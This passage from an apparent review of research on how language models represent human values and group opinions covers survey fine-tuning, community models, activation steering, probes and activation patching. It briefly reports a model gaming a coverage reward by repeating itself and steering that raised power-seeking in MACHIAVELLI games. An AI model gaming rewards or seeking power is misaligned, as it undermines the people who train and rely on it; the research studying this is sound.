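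A separate test supports the suspicion that the model learned a shortcut. After training on OpinionQA, the model became less certain and less accurate in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo plotted from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. The answers to those questions don't depend on opinion, so the model had probably learned to be less certain about option letters in general.

Jo then divided a larger set of Pew questions into eight topics, trained the model on one at a time and tested it on the others. With one exception, training on one topic improved the answers on every other. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related, citing the largest gains, which were from COVID-19 to trust in institutions, from politics to trust, and from technology companies to the culture surrounding technology.

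The model improved on almost every topic, as it would if it had learned a shortcut. If it had instead learned shared considerations, related topics should help each other most. Two of the three largest gains were on the trust questions, where the model may simply have started with more room to improve. Comparing each gain with the gain from softening on the same topic would help to separate these explanations.

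Open-ended answers were harder. Jo trained the same model on a tenth of the questions from *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. The average total variation distance on held-out questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched one that people had given fell from about 30% to 20%, or to 10% on the questions it had trained on. The training also improved the model's factual accuracy, but made it break off about a third of its short stories and tell jokes without punchlines.

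These experiments held out questions, but holding out a whole group is a harder test because the model can't have learned that group's usual answers during training. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) provides suitable data for this test in SubPOP, a dataset that links survey questions to the answers of specific subpopulations and is 6.5 times as large as earlier datasets. Training on SubPOP reduced the Wasserstein distance from human answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives.

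A reduction of that size could come from new facts about each group, better use of facts the model already had, or a more realistic spread of answers. Results for groups absent from training help distinguish these explanations. If training on Protestants and Catholics also improves a model's answers for Hindus, and by more than softening would, the model must be using information it already had about Hindus. The absent group also has to differ enough from the training groups. A model trained on Republicans could do well on conservatives by reusing its answers for Republicans, so a good test would include questions on which the two groups disagree.

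### Adding voices from outside the model

Researchers can also leave the main model as it is and give it material written by other models. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system with six small community models. Each is a copy of Mistral 7B with further training on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. The main model uses their comments differently for each kind of pluralism:

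- For Overton pluralism, all six comment on the question and the main model summarises the comments in one reply.
- For steerable pluralism, the main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested value or group, then answers with that comment in view.
- For distributional pluralism, the main model produces a set of answer probabilities after reading each comment, and the system averages them. The weights can follow the population, such as the shares of registered Democrats and Republicans.

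Coverage of the values that ValuePrism lists for a situation rose by an average of 68.5%. When ChatGPT classified whether a value supports an action, opposes it or could do either, its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 73.0%. Prompting it to reflect diverse values raised accuracy only to 65.9%. On OpinionQA, ChatGPT matched a group's most common answer 56.4% of the time with the community models and 53.1% without them.

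The pattern of gains makes it doubtful that ChatGPT lacked what the community models supplied. Accuracy rose most for political parties, by 8.3 points, as expected, since the community models were trained on political texts. But it also rose by 5.5 points for men and women and by 4.1 for racial groups, though no community model was trained for any of these groups. Some of the benefit may come from reading six comments of any kind. Six copies of Mistral without the community training, asked to comment from different angles, would be a suitable control.

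Even if the communities did supply new information, it would be stored outside the main model, so a good score for the whole system is weak evidence of how the main model itself represents values. Only the step of choosing a comment tests this, because ChatGPT has to recognise which comment a given group would favour. A variant that chose the community before seeing any comments reached only 45.5% on the value task, well below ChatGPT alone, so a badly chosen comment can evidently mislead the model.

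*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do without community training. For each question and country, a model chooses relevant attributes, such as religion or education, to add to age and gender. The system uses public statistics to build groups from these attributes, then has Mistral 7B write a persona and several differing perspectives for each group. A second model gives answer probabilities for each perspective, which the system averages within each group and then across groups.

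No survey answers enter this process. To compare it with methods that do need them, Wu and colleagues divided the GlobalOpinionQA questions into separate training and test sets. One rival, a method by Cao and colleagues, trains the model on the answer shares for the training questions. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances on the test questions:

| | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
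|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country named in the prompt | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Six community models | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Trained on survey answers | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic groups, several perspectives each | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Survey training gave the best result in the table with Mistral and the worst with Qwen2.5, so a single success or failure is weak evidence about what survey training in general can teach a model.

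The comparison in the last row favors any method that averages many answers, because Wu and colleagues calculated the probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates every preference. A model that leans 60/40 comes out at about 98/2, because (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ is about 58. The result from a single prompt will therefore nearly always look overconfident, while an average over dozens of perspectives regains some of the spread that the low temperature removed. This makes the row weaker evidence than it appears that the information was already in the models and only needed a better method to elicit it.

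Other results fit this explanation. Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, which is surprising if the method succeeds by representing the population's structure. Wu and colleagues found that larger groups had larger errors, which may explain why equal weighting worked better. Using the much larger Qwen3 32B instead of Mistral to write the perspectives didn't help. The system did much worse with only one perspective per group.

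The demographic information probably helps, since removing it while keeping several perspectives made results worse in nearly every case. Wu and colleagues also compared the method's output with the answers of real respondents who matched its groups. Writing several perspectives instead of one cut the average distance to these subgroups from 0.381 to 0.267. This rules out errors simply cancelling out across a country, but extra spread alone could also reduce the distance for every subgroup. Swapping the group labels would be a better test, because if the perspectives written for young Catholics matched elderly Muslims just as well, the labels would be contributing little.

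### Rewards for covering more views

Fu and colleagues trained small models to write Overton-pluralistic replies without being prompted to. They started from ValuePrism, removed near-duplicate perspectives and made sure every situation had at least five. The models first imitated about 16,000 replies by Qwen3 14B, each with a list of perspectives and a summary. Then, during reinforcement learning, a model wrote several replies to the same situation and learned to favour those with above-average rewards.

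The reward depended mostly on coverage, the share of reference perspectives that matched one in the reply. The reply also earned smaller amounts for perspectives that differed from each other and for correct formatting. A separate model judged the matches, and each reference could match only one perspective in the reply, so one vague sentence couldn't earn credit for several.

Training raised Qwen3 8B's coverage score on held-out situations from 21.0 to 47.2, above the 39.2 that GPT-5.4 scored when prompted to give several perspectives. But the held-out situations came from the same dataset as the training data, so the model had been trained to produce the kind of perspective that GPT-4 wrote for ValuePrism. On the OvertonBench questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, slightly above the trained Qwen3 8B's 0.428. Qwen3 8B had scored 0.337 with a prompt alone, so some of the improvement carried over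 to these questions.

That transfer could come from knowledge of more viewpoints or from the habit of listing them. The habit seems more likely, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 43.9 on the held-out situations after training, almost as much as the 8-billion-parameter model. If the score depended heavily on detailed knowledge of what people believe, the larger model should have had a bigger advantage. Listing standard considerations, such as autonomy, safety and fairness, may be enough to match most of ValuePrism's references.

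Fu and colleagues also found that without the reward for distinct perspectives, a model learned to repeat itself to get more matches. Its replies kept growing longer after the first 20 training steps, but its coverage was no better than with the reward. Restoring the reward kept the length stable. Even so, the training did not penalize distinct perspectives that nobody holds, so the model's replies would still need a test of validity.

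## Directions for values inside the model

Researchers who retrain a model have to infer from its new answers what it contained before retraining. A more direct method is to record the model's activations while it writes and search for a pattern that goes with a particular value.

### Finding a direction and testing its effect

At each layer of a language model, every token (a word or part of a word) has a list of activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, each list contains 3,584 numbers. A *value direction* is a direction in this space that goes with expressing a given value. The usual way to find one is to collect replies that express the value and replies that don't, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

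direction = mean over replies that express the value − mean over replies that do not

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If replies that express tradition average (5, 2) and other replies average (3, 1), the direction for tradition is (2, 1).

So far this is only a correlation. Traditional replies might also be longer or mention religion more often, in which case the direction would partly record length or religion. To test for cause and effect, researchers use *activation steering*. They add the direction to the activations while the model writes, and check whether its answers change:

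steered activations = activations + α × direction

With a strength α of 1, the average ordinary reply in the example moves from (3, 1) to (5, 2), the average for tradition.

### Values expressed with and without a prompt

Most steering tests use prompts. If prompts work through a separate mechanism inside the model, those tests reveal little about how the model handles values when no prompt requests them. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the directions for values that a model expresses unprompted with those for values that a prompt requests.

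Han and colleagues gave 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations to three small post-trained models: Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered once without instructions and once with a prompt that defined one of Schwartz's ten values and told them to prioritise it. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each reply expressed the value, and it agreed with human annotators on 91.5% of a 300-item sample. The researchers used these judgements to calculate two directions for each value, one from the unprompted replies and one from the prompted ones.

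They call the unprompted direction "intrinsic" and treat it as a sign of values the model learned in training. But the replies in the two sets answer different questions, so the direction may partly reflect what users asked about. In one of their examples, the reply that expresses achievement gives advice on getting a higher salary, and the reply that doesn't express it advises someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by their productivity.

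The unprompted and prompted directions for each value overlap. If they were (3, 1) and (3, −1), for example, their shared part would be (3, 0), and they would differ only in the second coordinate. Han and colleagues found the shared axis and the difference axis in the real activations using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main axes of a set of vectors. They also removed from each direction its component along the other and tested whether the remainder could still steer the model.

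The table shows how much each direction raised Qwen2.5 7B's score for the target value, averaged over the ten values. All the directions come from English replies. The language columns show results on Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale. The last column shows results for free-text answers in the same five languages, with GPT-4o scoring the answers out of ten.

| Direction added | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean | Average | Free text |
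|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 1.86 | 1.37 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.29 | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 1.49 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.95 | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 1.28 | −0.58 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.31 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.89 | 1.96 | 1.62 | 0.52 |

These effects are large, but the steering was also strong. Han and colleagues used an α of 4 for this model, so they added four times the average difference between the two sets of replies. They chose the highest strength that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by less than five points.

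The directions transferred well from English to the other languages in Qwen2.5 7B. They also transferred well in Llama at a strength of 2, but at a strength of 4 they lowered the questionnaire scores in Chinese and Korean. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the unprompted direction raised the English questionnaire score by 0.80 and lowered the score in every other language, by as much as 1.61 in Korean. Successful transfer rules out a direction that merely makes English words such as "tradition" more likely, but not one that favours such words in several languages. About a fifth of the words that the prompted remainder promoted most were not English, including Chinese words for safety and respect.

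On the questionnaire, the prompted direction kept 73% of its effect without the overlap between the two directions, while the unprompted direction kept only 27%. Han and colleagues conclude that a prompt adds something of its own. But in Qwen's free-text answers, both directions kept about half of their effect. The difference does appear in Llama's free-text answers, so it probably depends on both the model and the test.

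A test that doesn't use questionnaires gives better evidence that the directions affect behaviour. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B while it played text-adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records power-seeking and ethical violations. The unprompted direction for power raised power-seeking by 6.6% and violations by 9.0%, while the one for benevolence lowered them by 3.2% and 9.8%.

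They also looked for the neurons that contribute to each direction. Amplifying neurons that contribute to the shared axis raised Qwen2.5 7B's questionnaire score by 1.44, compared with 0.86 for neurons specific to prompting and 0.39 for neurons specific to unprompted replies. But the neurons are hard to interpret. Only 5% to 9% of those selected had a recognisable connection with values. The same three shared neurons are listed for both conformity and power, and one of them responds to words such as "daily" and "annual".

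### What this means for steering scores

The part specific to prompting points in a similar direction for all ten values and, according to Han and colleagues, reflects general compliance with instructions. A score from a prompted steering test therefore depends on both what the model has learned about the value and how readily it follows instructions. Two models that have learned the same things about a value can score differently, and training a model to follow instructions better could raise its score without teaching it anything about values.

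This mostly affects comparisons between models. If compliance raises every value's score by a similar amount, comparisons between values within one model are more reliable. However, Han and colleagues found that values with a high starting score had less room to rise. A tester comparing models could measure how well each one follows instructions unrelated to values, and take that into account.

Prompting also narrows how a model expresses a value. When Han and colleagues steered towards achievement, common words in the replies included "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted direction, and "work" and "project" with the unprompted one. Unprompted directions also spread their influence more widely over the vocabulary, scoring 0.313 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.141 for prompted ones. Using prompts that described the relevant behaviour without naming the value raised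 the prompted score only to 0.159. This helps to explain why models so often produce a caricature of a value when asked to express it.

### How closely the shared part fits the circle

If the shared axes carry information about values, their arrangement should resemble Schwartz's circle. Han and colleagues rotated and rescaled this arrangement to fit the circle as closely as possible. A perfect fit scores 1. Rotating and rescaling will make almost any arrangement fit somewhat, so they repeated the procedure with random directions and with shuffled value labels.

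| | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four broad domains, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Four broad domains, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Four broad domains, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Ten values, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Ten values, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Ten values, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The shared axes recover the four broad domains, such as self-transcendence and conservation, better than shuffled labels or random directions in all three models. The margin is convincing only for Qwen2.5 7B, because the uncertainty ranges for the other two models overlap heavily with those for random directions. For the ten values, the axes beat shuffled labels in all three models but barely beat random directions in two of them.

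The difference axes did not form a circle, but Han and colleagues show this only in a plot, without a score to compare with those in the table. The contrast between the shared and separate parts is therefore less certain than the fit of the shared part.

### Equal steering with different structure

Han and colleagues found all their directions by subtracting averages. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods of finding directions and tested whether each produced directions arranged like Schwartz's circle. They used 20 narrower values and built a dataset of 26,428 samples, each with a question, an answer that reflects a value and an answer that is neutral on it. Nearly all the samples come from Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of arguments that crowdworkers labelled with values. A language model wrote the neutral answers, and the researchers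 judged 89 of 100 generated answers valid.

Twenty values spaced evenly around a circle are 18 degrees apart. The expected similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between their values:

expected similarity = cos(18° × steps between the values)

Neighbouring values, such as caring for one's own group and concern for all people, should have a similarity of 0.95. Values five steps apart should be unrelated, with a similarity of 0, and values on opposite sides should have a similarity of −1. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 directions, which removes what they have in common, then calculated the similarity for each of the 190 pairs. The fit is the rank correlation between the calculated and expected similarities, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order.

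Four of the methods start from differences between activations. CAA subtracts average activations, as Han and colleagues did, and SAS first breaks the activations into more specific features. SphericalSteer uses the differences to rotate the activations, and ODESteer uses them to move the activations along a path. The other three methods, BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer, search for a change that makes the model favour the desired answer. The gain in the table is the percentage-point increase in how often the model picked the answer that reflects the target value.

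| Method | Fit, Qwen3.5 9B | Gain, Qwen3.5 9B | Fit, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS (differences) | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA (differences) | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer (differences) | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer (differences) | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO (behaviour) | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT (behaviour) | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
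| COLD-Steer (behaviour) | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

OPT and SphericalSteer steered Qwen about equally well, but only SphericalSteer's directions resembled the circle. Their steering scores differed by 0.2 points, which is less than one question on a test set of 400, with about 20 per value. Abootorabi and colleagues describe methods based on differences and methods optimised for behaviour as comparable at steering, which is fair for Qwen. On Llama, however, three of the methods based on differences gained more than twice as much as any method optimised for behaviour. The closest match on Llama is between ODESteer and BiPO, which gained 6.6 and 6.3 points but had fits to the circle of 0.31 and 0.11.

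All seven methods used the same two models, so the variation in fit can't come from what the models represent. A method that optimises behaviour can produce any direction that changes the answer, even one that has little to do with how the model normally handles the value. Successful steering therefore shows only that the researchers found some way to control the output. OPT's poor fit also isn't evidence that Qwen lacks organised information about values, since other methods found a good deal of structure in the same activations.

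### Scale, instruction tuning and related values

With CAA, the fit improved with size within each model family. It rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Size was not the only influence, since Gemma 4 31B reached 0.38, less than the 0.41 of Qwen3.5 4B. Activations without steering did not improve steadily with size, and neither did the directions from BiPO in the sizes tested.

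The fit was lower after instruction tuning for every method. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5 9B, it was 0.33 for SAS, about two-thirds of the base model's figure, and 0.24 for CAA, about half. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it agrees with other losses that researchers have found after post-training. However, *Spectrum Tuning* showed that light training can restore much of a model's ability to match human answers, so instruction tuning may have rearranged the information about values without removing it. Instruction tuning may also partly explain why Han and colleagues, who worked mainly with instruction-tuned models, found only a faint circle of ten values.

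Abootorabi and colleagues next steered the model towards each value and measured how its answers changed for the other 19. They corrected for some directions having strong effects on everything and some values being easy to raise. As in the tests with prompts, the theory predicts that the effect will decline with distance around the circle. On Qwen, the correlation with this predicted order was 0.33 to 0.83 for methods based on differences and 0.08 to 0.20 for methods optimised for behaviour. On Llama, it was 0.43 to 0.99 for methods based on differences and below zero for the others.

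Each of these correlations is based on only ten averages, one per distance. Across all the methods and both models, the fit with the circle predicted effects on related values slightly better than steering success did, by 0.06 on one measure and 0.18 on another.

Overlapping labels in the dataset could produce some of this pattern. Its 9,324 source arguments yielded about 25,500 pairs, so many arguments must appear under more than one value. If the same argument counts as an example of both caring and concern for all people, the two directions will be similar, and steering towards one will tend to raise the other. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sample in which about half the arguments had only one label. The fit fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS on Qwen, from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA, and from 0.22 to 0.12 for unsteered activations. It stayed near zero for methods optimised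 for behaviour. Overlapping labels may therefore account for a fair amount of the fit, and a sample with no overlap would be a better test.

Some overlap is expected, though, because compatible values go together in people too. Han and colleagues found in the *Value Portrait* data that each item of Schwartz's own questionnaire correlated with an average of 2.62 values. Removing all overlap would also remove part of what Schwartz's theory predicts.

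### From abstract values to concrete choices

Fitting the circle concerns how values relate to each other, but a value representation also has to be usable in new cases. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BACH-V* with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. They trained the probes on abstract statements about values, then applied them to stories and decisions.

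The study covers six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including equality, patriotism, courage and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 relevant sentences and 400 unrelated ones. The researchers then collected short explanations of these sentences and had GPT-4o score every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. They trained a probe at each layer of each model to predict the scores and chose the layer where the predictions were most accurate, usually one near the middle.

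In all six models, the probe for a value generally gave higher scores to stories about that value than to stories about the other values. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. A probe for curiosity has to respond to this story even though the word "curiosity" never appears. The probes' scores also agreed well with ratings of the same stories by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

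The probes also identified the right value in the models' reasoning about decisions. This test was easier than it sounds because the models were prompted to analyse each story "only from the perspective of human-value", which encouraged them to name the value. The training data has a similar weakness, because GPT-4o had to use the value's name in every relevant sentence. A probe could therefore learn to detect that name and the words that usually appear near it. The transfer to stories shows that the probes respond to more than the name, but they might only be detecting related words such as "discovered".

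Steering provides stronger evidence, because it tests whether the model uses the directions that the probes found. Adding these directions made the models more likely to judge that an ambiguous story involved the value, and more likely to choose an action that reflected it. Without steering, for example, Llama 3 8B chose to discuss a political dispute openly with a foreign friend. When steered towards patriotism, it chose to change the subject and emphasise its own country's good points.

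The judgements about stories are less convincing than the choices. One story says that a scientist persisted out of ego and "not by courage". When steered towards courage, Qwen3 8B answered that the story was related to courage because the story mentioned courage. Steering may simply have made the concept more prominent. That would explain a choice between two actions less well, at least if neither option names the value.

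Steering had no clear effect on judgements about abstract text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. They also give a simpler explanation, which is that nearly all the answers were already a firm yes or no, leaving little room for change. They had removed such one-sided cases from the concrete tests, so the abstract and concrete results are not directly comparable.

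The two ways of finding a direction can also give different results. In *Dual Mechanisms*, probes scored about 0.95 out of 1 at classifying replies. But steering Qwen2.5 7B with an unprompted probe's direction raised its questionnaire score by 1.72, compared with 2.41 for the difference between averages. A direction that separates replies well is not necessarily the one that affects the model's answers most.

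### Word meanings and supplied labels

Schwartz's circle may already be present in the language people use to describe values. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) converted the 57 items of a newer version of Schwartz's questionnaire into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Although the study collected no answers from people or models, the similarities between embeddings explained 55% of the variance in the similarities between values that earlier research had found in people's answers.

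Pellert and colleagues had to subtract the average embedding of the whole questionnaire to get this result. Without that step, shared features of the language make all the items look alike and hide the oppositions between values. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract an average for a similar reason. The circle among their directions might therefore show only that a text about helping friends resembles a text about helping strangers and differs from one about getting rich.

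The effects of steering are some evidence against this explanation, because similar meanings in a questionnaire don't by themselves explain why a direction for power would change a model's moves in a game. Still, a direction that makes words about status and control more likely might also make moves described in those words more likely.

A direction that captures word meaning may also partly capture values, because the way people use words depends partly on which aims tend to go together. A model that has learned this pattern from text has learned something about what people care about, but not necessarily how much weight any particular group gives each aim.

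A sharper test would use values that correlate differently in people than their positions on the circle predict. Openness to change and self-transcendence are neighbours on the circle, but Rudnev and colleagues found that they correlate negatively across countries. If a model's directions for the two are similar, they match the textbook theory or the meanings of the words, whereas opposed directions would match the priorities of real people more closely.

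*Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) describes two useful controls for a system that detects values in text. The first keeps the circular arrangement but puts the values in random order. The second replaces distances on the circle with distances based on how often two labels occur together. If 100 texts have at least one of two labels and 30 have both, the distance is 1 − 30/100 = 0.7. If these distances predict the similarities between value directions as well as Schwartz's circle does, there would be little reason to credit his theory. The random order would also give a fairer significance test for *Steering Geometry*. That paper reports a probability of less than one in ten trillion, but the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent when they all come from the same 20 directions.

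The theory also supplied many of the labels. GPT-4o-mini judged replies using Schwartz's definitions, in which benevolence and universalism both concern other people's welfare. A judge using them will tend to find both values in the same replies, which makes the two values' directions more alike. The labels don't include the circle, so the result isn't guaranteed, but they determine which ten or twenty directions the researchers look for. Labels based on which replies appeal to people with a given value, as in *Value Portrait*, would depend less on how a judge interprets the text.

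Even the best fit in *Steering Geometry*, 0.51, corresponds to only about a quarter of the variation in similarity between values. This score is hard to judge because human answers also match the ideal circle only approximately. Scoring human data the same way would give a realistic upper limit. The models are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters and usually fewer than 10 billion. The fit improved with size, so larger models may have a clearer circle, but the leading assistants have also had extensive post-training, which seems to weaken the circle.

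## Directions for groups inside the model

A direction for tradition doesn't show that a model has information about who values tradition. To answer as a member of a group, the model needs information about that group, and its answer has to depend on it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, separates three properties that studies of simulated respondents often treat as one:

- Information about a group is *readable* if a probe can recover the group or its opinions from the model's activations.
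- It is *faithfully arranged* if groups with similar opinions also have similar activations.
- It is *used* if the model's answers depend on it.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. It might give every group an arbitrary code, which a probe could learn to read, but similar groups would be no more likely to have similar codes. Another model might arrange the groups accurately and then give the same answer for all of them. A third might give answers that depend on the group in the wrong way, like the earlier model that reverses two groups.

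### A map of 169 groups

Robbani tested Mistral-7B, a small base model, against 15 Pew surveys. Each of the 169 groups combined two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and the combinations were of six types. For every pair of groups of the same type, Robbani calculated the average Wasserstein distance between their answers to as many as 300 questions. The model then read a short description of each group in four different wordings, and Robbani calculated the distances between the resulting activations. The two sets of distances give a score:

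fidelity = rank correlation between the survey distances and the internal distances

Suppose the survey distances between three groups are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.25. Internal distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 put the pairs in the same order, so the fidelity is 1. If the internal distances are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the fidelity is −0.5, even though a probe might tell the three groups apart perfectly.

Robbani measured fidelity at 1,089 places in the network. Most were attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In all six types, the best head had higher fidelity than the best layer's combined activations, probably because only a few heads carry this information and it gets diluted when the network adds their output to everything else.

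The best of 1,024 heads will score well partly by luck. With shuffled group labels, the best head could reach a fidelity of 0.34 to 0.46. Robbani therefore chose heads using half the groups and scored them on the other half, which gave fidelities of 0.21 to 0.63. One head in layer 11 was also significantly faithful for all six types without being selected separately for each.

Some of this could come from the labels, since similar groups often have similar names. After Robbani corrected for word similarity, the layer 11 head still had a fidelity of 0.35 to 0.59 in five types of groups. Fidelity fell the most for education and income, from 0.67 to 0.35, probably because their labels form an obvious order. For groups defined by race and religion, it was 0.23 and no longer significant. That type was also the weakest in Qwen3 8B, another base model, and in two versions of it trained further to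 simulate people.

### Whether answers depend on the map

Robbani next replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the model's answers came to those of the new group. The average improvement was about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37, which Robbani summarises as a shift of less than 2% of the error.

This figure understates the effect, because most of the error is unrelated to differences between groups. A perfect model would move by the real distance between the two groups. For groups defined by age and party, predicting each group's answers from the average of the others gives an error of 0.133, so two such groups must differ by at least that much on average. The model moved by 0.0165 for this type, at most about an eighth as far as a perfect model would, so it still made very little use of the identity.

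*Activation patching* tests whether the internal information affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on a prompt about one group, replaces some activations with those recorded for another group, and checks whether the answer moves towards the second group's real answers. Robbani replaced the output of all 32 heads in a layer at the point where the prompt states the identity. The last column of the table gives the probability of getting an effect at least as large as the observed one by chance when patching layer 11.

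| Groups defined by | Fidelity | Shift after replacing the identity in the prompt | Patching, chance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.0165 | 2.2% |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.0194 | 23% |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.0020 | 15% |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.0032 | 11% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.0176 | 0.2% |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 27% |

Only the result for race and ideology remains significant after correcting for the number of tests, and its fidelity is the second lowest of the six types. Robbani concludes that a faithful map doesn't determine whether the model uses the information. The results cover only 12 pairs of groups in each type, so they are good evidence that fidelity and use don't always go together but weak evidence of how often they don't. The model may also hold the same information in several layers, in which case replacing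 one layer would change little.

Patching only the faithful head in layer 11 never moved answers significantly in the right direction. For race and religion, it moved them the wrong way in all 12 pairs. A developer who tried to correct a model's answers through this head could therefore make them worse.

All these answers were measured as probabilities of option letters, which can hide what a model has learned. In Meister and colleagues' study, the percentages GPT-4 stated did depend on which group the prompt named, so the near-absence of an effect in Mistral may not hold for larger models or other ways of asking.

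### Opinions read from activations

The study closest to Robbani's is *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, 2026), which trained probes to predict the answers of 22 demographic groups from a model's activations. The probes' predictions matched people's answers 52% to 66% better than the model's next-token probabilities did. The probes were competitive with fine-tuning the model and used nearly 300 times less computation.

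The information appeared rapidly in the middle layers. Jahanparast and colleagues traced the gap between the probes and the answers to the last step in the network, which converts activations into a probability for each token. If they are right, a model can carry information about opinions until that step and still give an inaccurate answer. This would help explain why Meister and colleagues found next-token probabilities much less accurate than stated percentages.

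They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of more specific features, only a few of them active at once. Some features in the attention heads responded selectively to particular groups, and changing them moved the model's answers closer to or further from those groups' answers. This shows that answers *can* depend on information about a group. Robbani's identity swap measures how much they do in ordinary use, so both results can be true.

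Robbani also trained probes on Mistral's activations and added a useful control, a prediction that ignores the group and averages the other groups' real answers to the same question. These are the average distances from the survey:

| | Age and party | Education and income |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Average of other groups' answers | 0.133 | 0.135 |

For age and party, the model's own answers were at a distance of 0.300. The probe did clearly better than that, but much worse than the prediction that ignored the group. The probe also failed to put the groups in the right order on individual questions. The correlation with the real order was at most 0.07 for the probes and 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers, while the highest correlation possible given the survey's sampling error was 0.81 to 0.86.

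The probes had apparently learned what answers to each question tend to look like, but hardly anything about which group would agree more. A gain like the one Jahanparast and colleagues report needs the same control before it counts as evidence about particular groups.

The map can still be faithful on average, because fidelity combines hundreds of questions and small signals add up. A model might encode that young and older Democrats are alike overall, but not that they disagree about a particular policy. That is closer to a stereotype than to a set of weights, which would predict where two groups disagree. A linear probe could miss such weights, though, because in the small model of shared considerations a verdict multiplies weights by scores, and a probe that only adds up activations can't do this unless the network has already done it. The network can multiply, but its answers ordered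 the groups almost as badly as the probe did.

### A political axis with two ends

Evidence for a shared structure is stronger in American politics. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three 7-billion-parameter chat models to write statements from the perspectives of 552 politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress. They trained probes on each attention head to predict the politicians' positions on a liberal–conservative scale derived from their votes. In each model, the best probe's ranking of politicians outside the training set had a correlation of about 0.85 with their actual ranking on the scale. Adjusting the most predictive heads also made the models' essays more liberal or more conservative.

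This correlation is weaker evidence of the probes' precision than it seems, because a probe that detected only a politician's party would score about 0.87 if the two parties were equal in size and did not overlap on the scale. The probes' results on news outlets are more informative. Kim and colleagues trained the probes only on politicians, but they also predicted the political slant of news outlets, with a correlation of 0.80 for Llama 2. The models must therefore represent politicians and news outlets on something like a common axis.

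Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, come closer to testing whether liberals and conservatives draw on the same considerations, which a common axis doesn't show. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to take on the persona of either an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and recorded its activations for about 9,500 common words. They also built 33 directions from pairs of opposites, such as good and bad, soft and hard, or collective and individual.

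Without a persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was almost uncorrelated with its position between "good" and "bad" (correlation 0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75). With the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were also closer to "good" (0.79).

This reversal almost follows from the prompt, which names the party. The axes that don't mention party are better evidence. The table shows how closely two of them pointed towards "good":

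| Similarity to "good" | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Collective, as opposed to individual | 0.29 | About 0 |
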